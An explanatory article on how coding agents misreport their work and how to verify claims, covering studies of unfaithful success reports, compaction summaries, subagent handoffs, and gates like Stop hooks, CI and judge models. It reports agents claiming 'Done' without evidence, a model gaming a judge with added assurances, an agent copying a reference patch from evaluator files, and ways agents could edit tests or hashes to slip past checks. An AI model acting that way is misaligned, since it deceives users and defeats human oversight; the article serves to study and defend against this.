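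In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. One user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and reported that they would now exist, but nobody had checked that they did. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding all its database commands because each block of them began with a comment.

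The 69.3% figure covers only the unfaithful claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon notice a feature that doesn't work, but few will test an explanation of why a player was silent. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

### Four reports and their records

For any claim, a reader can ask what happened, what the agent claimed, and which record would show whether the two match. The table lists the answers for four of the SWE-chat cases.

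| Task | What was real | What the agent claimed | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a pull request | A merge, 225 passing tests and a push | "Done" | The commit that the pull request points to |
| Deploy a fix | A pushed fix and a healthy service | "deployed and healthy" | The commit named in the health result |
| Repair a plugin that hangs | A start-up test that passed in 19 milliseconds with a mock client | The plugin would start normally, without hanging | Starting the plugin in the real tool |
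| Check code for errors | A Biome run over 236 files | "All clean" | Biome's full output |

The user had asked for the pull request to be updated and saw that it still showed conflicts. The agent pushed to the wrong place again, then pushed the merge to the contributor's copy of the repository and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to the right commit and could be merged. Checking the pull request this way before writing "Done" would have exposed the mistake. The 225 tests couldn't have exposed it, because they check what the code does, not where it is stored.

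To check the claim in the deployment case, a reader only had to compare the commit in the health result with the commit that contained the fix. Agents also mix up versions in other ways. One reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports for both practice cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run.

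The transcript has no record of the plugin being started in OpenCode, the coding tool it was for. A reader could have seen from this that the claim was unsupported, but not that it was false. The agent had written that it "should start normally", which leaves room for doubt, but the agent then assured the user without hedging that start-up wouldn't hang.

The agent kept only one line of Biome's output, which ends with "No fixes applied." Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, though it looks like a clean result. The agent's build had succeeded, which may have made "All clean" look more plausible. Repeating the check without the filter would have taken less than a second.

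### Questions to ask about each claim

Yang and colleagues turn their four categories into questions for whoever has to accept the work. Applied to the invoicing tool, they look like this:

1. Has anyone seen the result the user needs, under the conditions in which it has to work? This is the question for "e-mail works" or "all done". The reader goes back to the original request, lists what it requires, and marks what the agent tried. If the agent sent one invoice in euros, discounted invoices in dollars are still unchecked.

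2. What was the full result of the command? This applies to counts, test results and phrases such as "no errors". The reader opens the complete output, and recounts if the number matters.

3. Does the evidence belong to this feature and this version? The reader compares the file, the commit and the place of delivery with those in the request. A passing test for the PDF preview is no evidence about the PDF attached to an e-mail.

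4. What rules out other causes? If the agent blames a faulty library for the crash in PDF export, the reader looks for a check that would have come out differently with another cause. In the case of the silent audio player, an earlier assessment had suggested only that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that it carried none.

Checking every sentence this way would take too long, so it makes sense to start with the claims people will rely on when deciding what to accept, merge or deploy. A wrong file count may change nothing, but a false claim that a fix is "already on that PR" could leave users without the fix while everyone believes they have it.

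To find out how often reports contain unfaithful claims, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 that qualified as work reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Because 100 of the 162 had more than one, a reader who finds one unfaithful claim should check the other claims too.

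The 37.24% describes only the sessions studied, which come from public repositories whose developers volunteered to share their logs. Claude models account for 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat. Company projects with stricter release procedures might produce different results. The figure could also be too low for these sessions. Some claims remained unresolved because the evidence was missing, and a report with only such claims counts among the 273 in which the researchers found nothing wrong. Abandoned work may have left no logs.

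### What happens after someone objects

The researchers could follow 286 of the admitted cases from the report to the end of the repair. These took an average of 4.29 more user turns, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

These times leave out whatever the user spent reading, testing and typing between the agent's messages. They also include work the agent had to do anyway, such as pushing the merge to the right place, so the false claim is responsible for only part of the time measured.

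Correcting even a wrong number can require changing a project file. The agent with the to-do list had saved its incorrect count of 14 in one. After the user asked about the count, the agent counted again and corrected the file. The correction went into a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated version.

Users also sounded less satisfied. A language model labelled the emotions in their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Dissatisfaction appeared in 40.28% of 849 messages from these cases, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. Excluding users' first objections, the rate was still 30.71%. The comparison doesn't separate annoyance at the report from annoyance at broken software, which people feel even when an agent describes it honestly.

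### Wording a claim that the records support

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what nobody has checked yet. A report can include all of this and still be short. The table shows the agent's "Done" alongside two invented alternatives.

| Wording | Text | What the user still has to check |
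|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "Done." | Apparently nothing |
| Supported | "I merged the changes, and all 225 provider tests pass on the merge commit. I pushed it to a new branch in the main repository. I haven't checked whether the pull request now contains it." | The pull request |
| Hedged throughout | "I attempted the merge and ran some tests. There may still be problems, so please verify everything." | The merge, the tests and the pull request |

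The supported wording includes all the real progress and shows the user the one place where the work went wrong. A real report would also give the commit's identifier. Having to write the last sentence might lead the agent to check the pull request, which is quick to do.

The hedged wording contains no false claim, but it isn't much more useful than "Done". A warning helps only if it applies to some claims and not to others. Suppose an agent has confirmed four of the invoicing tool's ten features with end-to-end tests. If it reports only that some features may not work, the user has to check all ten, whereas naming the four would leave only the other six to check. Users who get the same general warning with every report will probably stop reading the warning.

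One agent in the study reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven locations. In one of them, a button on a chart, it had only imported the code for the tooltip and never displayed it. A good correction still lists the locations the agent did update and marks the button as unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know which locations were finished.

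If a grader used in training only deducts points for false claims, an agent can avoid deductions by claiming almost nothing. The researchers propose, but haven't run, a test in which an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report all describe the same work. The score for the work should be the same for all three, while a separate score for reporting should be highest for the accurate one.

They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project in which a model learned to predict the output of tools. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but didn't make the predictions more accurate.

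### What an automated checker catches

Checking claims by hand takes time, so the researchers built a GPT-6 Astra detector called FaithDetector. It uses the four categories as a guide and gives each checkable claim a verdict, with the relevant excerpts and a reason. Its input excludes anything that happened after the report, such as a complaint from the user.

The comparison with the one-sentence request to the same model covers 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The researchers had already decided which of these claims were unfaithful. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

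| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Found, of 100 unfaithful claims | 87 | 60 |
| Missed, of 100 unfaithful claims | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms raised along the way | 9 | 16 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. If about 91% of flags are right, 87 correct flags come with about 9 wrong ones. So with FaithDetector, a reviewer would look at about 96 flagged claims, find 87 real problems and miss 13 others. With the plain request, the reviewer would miss 40.

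The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. The published rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful in this evaluation, and that FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful ones. Suppose only one claim in 20 is unfaithful and the detector's error rates stay the same. Then for every 100 unfaithful claims there are 1,900 faithful ones, which produce about 43 false alarms, and a third of all flags are wrong. A team with very reliable agents would therefore have to dismiss a larger share of flags than these results suggest.

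FaithDetector is better than the plain request at detecting when a claim and the code differ in detail. For example, one agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, and the plain request didn't.

FaithDetector's strictness also causes false alarms. Another agent reported that installing a project's libraries had created a certain file. The file had been missing before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

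The comparison doesn't show why FaithDetector does better. Unlike the plain request, it has both the categories and a fixed procedure, so going through the report claim by claim might account for much of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Nobody has tested whether people make better decisions when they see its flags.

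FaithDetector works only from the records, so it can detect that nobody started the plugin in OpenCode but can't start the plugin itself. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checker that also examines the finished work. It lists the claims before it checks anything, so that the evidence can't influence which claims it tests. For each required check, it then decides whether the recorded tool calls are enough or it has to examine what the agent delivered. A checker can use the transcript to determine whether 225 tests passed, for example, but has to look at the pull request to see which commit it contains.

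### Following a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer may also want to see the evidence for a claim instead of a verdict. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that draws a map of an agent's session. The tool runs alongside Codex and keeps an unaltered copy of the transcript, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A model groups the records into small units, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting, editing and validating. Labelled arrows show, for example, that an edit produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim. The reviewer starts at the final claim and follows the arrows back to the original output.

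In one of the two example sessions, GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX that finds a shortest path through given points in a given order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library treats missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its closing message reported one passing run. The map shows that the first run had tested the order of the points and that the later test covered the safeguard, so a reviewer can see which behaviour "passing" refers to.

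Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures, so their tool can't be compared directly with FaithDetector. FaithDetector's verdicts seem more useful for sorting many reports, while a map may help more with a long, high-stakes session. But a model also draws the map's arrows, and it can leave one out or connect a claim to the wrong test, so the reviewer still has to open the output behind an arrow marked "supports".

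## Handing work on to a new session or another agent

Yang and colleagues could check an agent's claims because they had the transcript. An agent that takes over a job usually gets a text about the earlier work instead, in one of three ways:

- **Compaction.** When the transcript approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness replaces most of it with a summary, usually written by the same model.
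- **A progress file.** One session leaves notes in the repository, and the next session starts by reading them.
- **A subagent's message.** The main agent gives part of the job to a second agent and reads its closing message.

In all three cases, the tool results behind the text are no longer in the prompt, so a test that passed can look much like one that someone only meant to run. The results may still be on disk, since Claude Code saves its transcripts, but an agent that sees no reason to doubt the text is unlikely to look there.

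Most sessions are too short for compaction. In SyFI TraceLab's logs of real use, 4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions had at least one compaction. Those sessions averaged 2.3 compactions with Claude and 4.2 with Codex.

### From "should work" to an assumption

Suppose an agent replaces the stub behind the invoicing tool's "Send" button, but compaction begins before it has tried the button. The claim could change like this:

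| Where | What it contains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Last message before compaction | "I've rewritten the e-mail function, so sending should work now." | The edit, but no run |
| Summary | "E-mail function rewritten, sending works." | The message |
| Progress file at the end of the session | "Done: e-mail. Next: payment reminders." | The summary |
| Next session | Reminders that call the e-mail function, tested with a mock | The progress file |

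In this invented example, shortening the text accidentally removed the word "should", so the next session had no reason to ask whether e-mail worked. If the reminders never arrive, the agent will probably look for the fault in the reminder code first.

The instructions for writing summaries do little to prevent this. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by Codex CLI, which requires current progress, key decisions and clear next steps, but does not require the commands, exit codes or commits behind them. The next model is told that it has access to the state of the tools and that it should "build on the work that has already been done and avoid duplicating work". It could therefore check the summary, but it may treat repeating a test as duplicating work.

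*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works on the output of the earlier ones and can only discard more information. But the summary can still gain text, because the model writing it adds its own plans and interpretations.

### Two results from a killed script

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes such an inherited claim in Claude Code. On 11 July 2026, its author had the agent, running on Opus 4.7, start a script to send a series of queries to an online service and save the answers in a file. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal, but a time limit stopped the script before it could save them. The exit code was 143, which means that something outside the script stopped it.

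The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with their results, and didn't flag the exit code as a problem. A new session, running on the older Opus 4.6, accepted both as confirmed data. So did the author and a separate Claude chat in which the author mentioned them. When someone finally opened the output file, it contained only 11 query attempts, all of which had failed with an error.

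The report doesn't explain how a script that never wrote its results left a file with 11 failed attempts. The failed attempts may come from another run. If so, the file shows only that nobody had saved the values for A1 and A2, not that they were wrong. The title's claim that such tools "fabricate" results seems too strong for values that had appeared on the screen. The mistake in the summary was presenting them as finished work.

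The author counts four "structurally identical" failures over two days, including this one. The other three were:

- A database synchronisation had failed silently for twenty days because the code to insert records was missing. The model reported the system as operational.
- The model treated a dictionary lookup function as applied, although nothing had run it on the data.
- The model reported a list of files as current when it was weeks out of date.

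In all four cases, the model relied on text in its prompt and didn't check the outside world. But the descriptions of these three don't mention a compaction summary, so they are weak evidence about compaction in particular.

One person's report on his own work can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, and this one also leaves the cause uncertain. It doesn't include the summary or the log, and the author acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't documented compaction in enough detail to tell a design decision from an oversight. A single informal test suggested that Codex handles interrupted runs better, but the author ran it in a clean environment with no prior work and has since deleted the files.

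*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* calls the finding reproducible and gives a procedure: start a slow script that prints as it goes, let the time limit stop it, resume the session, and compare the summary with the output file. It reports no results from repeating the procedure, and it appeared on the day of the main failure, which left little time to try. Twenty repetitions would give at least a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs.

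The proposed remedy makes sense even without a rate. The harness should keep each command's exit code with its output, and any nonzero code should lead to a new check or a label such as "unconfirmed". That would have caught the stopped script, but not a failed command whose filter returned zero.

### Controlled studies of summaries

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found that 21 of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems ask for decisions or next steps. The paper then studied the summaries from one such system, OpenClaw, on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. A judge model decided whether each of 26,881 summary entries had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary.

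| Part of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the judge missed some sources. A to-do without a source isn't a mistake, since a plan comes from whoever makes it, but the agent can't tell later which entries record something that happened.

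In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log answered yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to "no". The summary recorded the request as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. The task failed in two of three runs. When the researchers' tool removed that decision from the summary, the agent went back to the original request and succeeded every time.

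Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29, the agent was carrying out a particular summary entry, and the tool outputs supported only four of those entries. These numbers alone don't prove that the entries caused the failures, because agents are supposed to follow next steps and probably do so in successful runs too.

Removing the unsupported entries is a better test. When this was done on two benchmarks with two models each, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest gain was from 64.3% to 73.2%, still below the 78.6% the agent reached when it kept its full history.

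The removed entries were correct almost as often as the ones that stayed (90.6% and 92.2%), so the gain doesn't come simply from deleting false statements. One likely reason is that the agent could still read the original instruction and no longer had a paraphrase competing with it. In a coding job with many user messages, compaction may remove some of the original instructions, which Min and Chen didn't test.

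*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, including 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench. For each task, the researchers interrupted a successful run partway through and had one of twelve models shorten the history to a tenth of its length. An agent then continued from the summary and the files as the interrupted run had left them. It could take no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

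On average, agents finished 56.7% of all tasks and about 74% of the coding tasks. The test is much harsher than normal compaction. The coding histories were only a few thousand tokens long, so summaries were at most a few hundred tokens, and an agent could fail just by taking a few extra steps.

In one of the search tasks, a guess was passed on as a fact. The agent was looking for a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. It found Emmanuel College in Australia, which matched two clues and contradicted two. In the original run, the agent kept searching and found the right school. But one model headed its summary "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from it gave the wrong answer after two actions. The first agent had also added "gold rush town" to its searches, although the question doesn't mention a gold rush. All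 twelve summaries included this as if it were part of the task.

Chen and colleagues examined the failed runs for such errors. Summaries presented an open hypothesis as settled in 56.7% of the runs that ended early (the match with the average success rate is a coincidence) and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. Agents also made the opposite mistake, repeating finished work in 54.8% of the failed runs where this was possible. They skipped unfinished work, or claimed to have done it, in 9.8% of the failed runs where that was possible.

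These percentages describe only failures, and they combine coding with searching and office work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. There is good evidence that summaries change the status of information, but neither experiment measures how often a coding agent's summary records planned work as done.

Developers have tried a few safeguards. Hermes, another agent system, puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as instructions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding agents and finds that only Gemini CLI checks its summaries. Gemini CLI asks the model whether important information has been lost, which wouldn't necessarily reveal that the summary had added a claim that the software works.

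A model may also be a poor judge of its own summary. When Min and Chen used the summarising model as the judge, results were worse than with no pruning in three of four combinations.

### Claims from subagents

A subagent may make a hundred tool calls, but the main agent normally sees only its closing message, which arrives as a tool result. This result shows only that the subagent wrote a message, whereas other tool results in the prompt are the best evidence available because they exist only if a command ran.

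Smyth and colleagues found that main agents admitted fewer of their gaps when they used subagents. They also cited Anthropic's documentation that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If a subagent does this, the main agent can't report the uncertainty because the subagent never mentioned it.

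The risk of a false claim also grows with the number of reports. Suppose ten subagents each check one feature of the invoicing tool, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting that its feature works. The chance that at least one report is false is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the main agent could repeat all ten reports faithfully and still be wrong when it writes "All ten features work".

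The subagent should therefore point to its evidence, such as a saved log and the commit it tested. The main agent can then open the log, or rerun the check if a lot depends on the result. This is still necessary when a separate agent reviews the work. In an engineering post from March 2026, a developer at Anthropic describes early reviewer agents that found real problems, explained them away as minor, and approved the work.

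### A list on which everything starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, proposes a way to carry work across many sessions. The agent spends the first session on setup and writes no features. It creates a Git repository, a script that starts the program, a progress file and a list of everything the program must do. In each later session, the agent reads the progress file, starts the program, works on one feature, tests it, commits the code and updates the progress file.

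In an experiment to copy the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 features, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. One was that a user can open a new chat, type a question, press Enter and see an answer, as BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* recounts. Every feature had test steps and began with the status "passes: false". An entry for the invoicing tool could look like this:

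```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "The customer receives the invoice by e-mail",
  "steps": [
    "Open the test invoice and press Send",
    "Open the test mailbox",
    "Check that one message arrived with the correct PDF"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The agent may change the last line only after carrying out the steps. For a web application, it carries them out with a tool that operates a browser as a user would. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post, notes that such a tool can miss some things, such as the browser's own alert windows.

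Marking each feature "false" at the start makes it less harmful to forget an update. If a session ends before the agent updates the list, a working feature still counts as failing, and the next session spends a few minutes retesting it. With a list of finished work, a feature entered too early can go unnoticed until a user finds the fault. The long list also makes a new session less likely to mistake a half-built program for a finished one.

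Anthropic chose JSON over Markdown because its models were less likely to overwrite or delete entries in JSON, but the accounts of the experiment give no rates. Neither format prevents an agent from changing "false" to "true" without running a test. In Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, a program runs each feature's check and sets its status. Bernstein also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the list, and won't load the list if the hash no longer matches. This catches careless edits, but an agent that can run code could calculate a new hash unless the original is stored out of its reach.

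The March 2026 post adds a step before coding starts, in which the agent that builds and the agent that reviews agree on what "done" means for the next block of work. One block had 27 criteria. The developer compared this harness with a single agent on a request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the keyboard, while the harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The developer ran each only once, and the harness also had a planner and a reviewer, so the comparison doesn't measure what a feature list contributes.

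Anthropic's earlier harness also cleared the prompt between sessions and started a fresh agent from the notes, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit and compaction alone didn't prevent this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had mostly stopped doing this and went back to compaction, though Greenblatt still saw Opus 4.5 finish suspiciously close to the limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve.

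### A progress record that keeps its evidence

Even a correct "passes: true" loses its value if nobody knows which version passed. A progress record can keep this information by separating results, pending checks and plans. For the invoicing tool, it might contain:

| Part | Entry | Evidence or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Results | PDF export works for invoice 1042. | `invoice export --id 1042 --format pdf` returned exit code 0 at commit 7c1e9a2. The PDF opens and shows the correct total. The full output is in `logs/export-1042.txt`. |
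| Results | The check of 11 old invoices did not finish. | The time limit stopped it with exit code 143. Two totals appeared in the terminal, but there is no results file. Run it again. |
| Pending checks | The e-mail function now contacts the mail server. Nobody has run it. | Press "Send" for the test invoice and open the test mailbox. |
| Pending checks | An earlier session assumed that the mail server accepts large attachments. | Send an invoice with a 10 MB attachment. |
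| Plans | Payment reminders. | No code yet. Start after the e-mail check passes. |

An entry moves to "Results" only when it has a command and a commit, and it returns to "Pending checks" if the code it depends on changes. The second row is for stopped runs, and listing A1 and A2 there would have kept them from looking like finished results.

No one has tested this layout. The closest measurement is from Chen and colleagues, who also had agents continue the coding tasks with only the task and the partly changed files, and no summary or history.

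| Point of handover | Files only | Files and summary |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 66.7% solved | 64.0% solved |
| Halfway | 58.1% solved | 72.7% solved |
| Three quarters | 71.9% solved | 86.1% solved |

The summary didn't help early in the job, but it helped a good deal later, probably because it contained things the files don't show, such as rejected ideas and remaining steps. The space in a progress record is therefore better used for what has been tested, what failed and what hasn't been tried than for a long description of the code, which the next agent can read.

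The next session can also limit the damage from a wrong entry by repeating the check its work depends on most. For example, before it writes any reminder code, the agent can press "Send" once and look in the test mailbox.

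## Setting up checks that do not depend on the agent's word

A manual check, such as pressing "Send" and looking in the test mailbox, helps in the next session only if someone remembers to repeat it. A gate is a check outside the model that must pass before work counts as done. Its value depends mostly on whether the agent can skip or change it.

### Telling the agent to check its work

The easiest measure is an instruction, such as "Run the tests before you finish and show the output". It can go in the prompt or in a file the agent reads at the start of each session (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex). Anthropic recommends always giving Claude a check it can run, because otherwise Claude stops when the work looks done and the user has to find every mistake.

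An agent that follows the instruction leaves a test result in its transcript, but the instruction doesn't yet enforce the check, because nothing stops an agent that ignores it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as advisory and warns that Claude overlooks rules when the file is too long.

There is some controlled evidence that such instructions help. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, had an agent repair 112 historical security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The agent, OpenCode running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 (a 2025 model), tried each bug once with a prompt that included the scripts for building the project and running its existing tests, and once without those scripts.

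The researchers then rebuilt each patched project and ran the input that had triggered the bug ten times. They also ran the tests that the project's developers had written for the real fix, which the agent never saw.

| Bugs | Crash gone, without instructions | Crash gone, with instructions | Developers' tests passed, without | Developers' tests passed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C or C++ | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
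| 62 in Go | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| 25 in Rust | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

Differences in how projects build could plausibly explain the 20-point gain in C and C++. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with the same standard commands, while C and C++ projects each do it differently, so an agent without instructions may never manage to test its patch. But 20 points is only five bugs. Even if the other 20 bugs came out the same both times, five differences in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 16 times.

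The gain was also mostly in stopping the crash, and only two more C and C++ patches passed the developers' tests. A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two limits, shows how a patch can stop a crash and still fail those tests. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a non-text value as text. A patch that rejects every such mixture of types stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the developers' new test detects that.

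In another comparison, the agent received the input that triggers the bug. For the Go bugs, this input was a short, readable program, and the share of crashes fixed rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. For the C and C++ bugs, the input was usually a hard-to-read data file, and neither share changed. Giving an agent a check therefore seems to improve mainly what the check measures. Newer models also write patches that stop the crash but fail the developers' tests, though less often. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 90.2% of the crashes, but a third of those patches failed the tests.

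In these experiments, the agent could still stop at any time. The outside check that Cuadron and Gupta added to chains of requests is closer to a gate, and it raised the completion rate. Most of the gates below are supported only by practitioners' advice.

### A script that runs when the agent tries to stop

Claude Code can run a user's own script at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* calls such a script a hook. A Stop hook runs every time Claude finishes a response. If the script returns exit code 0, the turn ends. If it returns 2, Claude Code passes the script's error message to Claude, which has to continue. A Stop hook for the invoicing tool could look like this:

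```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! ./run-tests.sh > /tmp/test-output.txt 2>&1; then
  echo "Tests failed. Read /tmp/test-output.txt." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The script saves everything the tests print, and Claude receives the sentence after `echo`.

It's easy to get a hook's exit code wrong. By default, Claude Code lets the turn end on most error codes other than 2. Test programs usually return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only called `./run-tests.sh` would let the agent stop with failing tests. A hook that crashes because of a missing program would normally let the agent stop too.

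Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between. To avoid such loops, Anthropic suggests that the script let Claude stop if the hook has already sent it back to work. The agent then gets one chance to repair the tests, and the turn can end even if they still fail. Someone who wants stricter enforcement can leave out this exception and treat any turn that ends at the eight-block limit as unfinished.

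A passing hook shows that the tests passed on the files on that machine at that moment, including uncommitted files. Claude Code runs the hook even when Claude has only stopped to ask a question, so if the tests take two minutes and Claude responds 30 times a day, they take an hour a day. It therefore makes sense to put quick tests in the hook and run the slow ones later.

An agent that can edit the tests or the script can weaken the gate. Another of Anthropic's example hooks blocks edits to protected files, but it covers only Claude's editing tools, so Claude can still change the files with a shell command. Protection is stronger if the harness restricts where commands can write, or if the user keeps the tests somewhere the agent can't reach.

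### Building on a clean machine

Continuous integration, or CI, was common long before coding agents. Whenever someone pushes a commit, a server copies it to a fresh machine, installs the libraries the project lists, builds the program and runs the tests. It works the same way whether Claude Code, Codex or a person wrote the code.

A CI pass shows that a particular commit builds and passes its tests without relying on anything that happened to be on the developer's computer. A CI run would expose the unlisted libraries that kept almost a third of the projects in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* from running. Setting up CI for a small program may take a few hours, and each run takes minutes. Anthropic advises having the agent check its own work during the session as well, because results from CI, human testers and real users all arrive later.

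A failed continuous integration (CI) run doesn't stop anything unless the project blocks the commit from being merged or released. Cursor had already announced its browser project when outsiders looked and found that its automatic checks were failing. The CI instructions are also usually stored in the repository, where an agent can edit them to remove a test, so a person should approve any change to them.

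The checking program can also be at fault. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch that failed because the agent had added its own tests to a file that the developers' tests also changed, and the checking program couldn't combine the two versions. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. The researchers fixed this by having the program restore those files before adding the developers' tests.

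In an earlier version of the setup, the agent could read the evaluator's files. It found a configuration file that pointed to the developers' own patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly. The researchers now give the agent a separate folder containing only what it is allowed to see. A team with held-out tests should do the same.

### Why reading the report is a weak check

A gate can also use a second model to judge whether the work is finished. With Claude Code's `/goal` command, the user states a condition, and a small, fast model decides after each turn whether it holds. This check costs little, but according to Anthropic, the model reads the conversation and can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has shown it. The company therefore recommends conditions that specify the proof, such as "`npm test` exits 0". If the condition is "e-mail works", the second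 model may have only Claude's assurance as evidence.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well models detect such assurances when they are false. Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program checks whether each run succeeded by comparing the database's final state with what the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed.

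Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 failures (35.6%), or about 6% of all runs, the agent claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because the sorting relies on wording and the final result, the count may include some agents that did issue a refund but got another detail wrong.

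On AppWorld, which Min and Chen also used, agents report in a database whether they succeeded. Advani left out runs without a report and agents that always report success. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, agents reported success 75.8% of the time. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

He then gave five models a set of runs from tau2-bench and asked them whether the agent had completed the task in each one. The table shows how well they distinguished false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

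| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | Whole run and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

Four of the five judges did better when they couldn't see the agent's closing message. Neither a checklist nor an instruction to go through the run step by step raised any judge above 0.64. These judges could see the tool results, so a judge with only the work report would have even less evidence.

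Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted the failure. That alone is weak evidence, since an admission makes a failure easy to spot. Advani also ran a more direct test, which he calls preliminary, by rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style. This changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, although the agent's work was the same.

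Advani recommends a simple statistical classifier that learns which words and actions go with false success. On tasks it hadn't seen, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. He reports that it catches 72% of false successes when people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and almost half of the judge's. If half of all runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can catch only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the runs. The classifier still looks better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are. But like the judge, it reads only the record of the run, so it is easier to fool than a check of the database.

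These results may not carry over to the newest judges or to coding. All five of Advani's judges are older, and FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, did much better by comparing each claim with the records. A customer-service record may also contain less proof than a build log.

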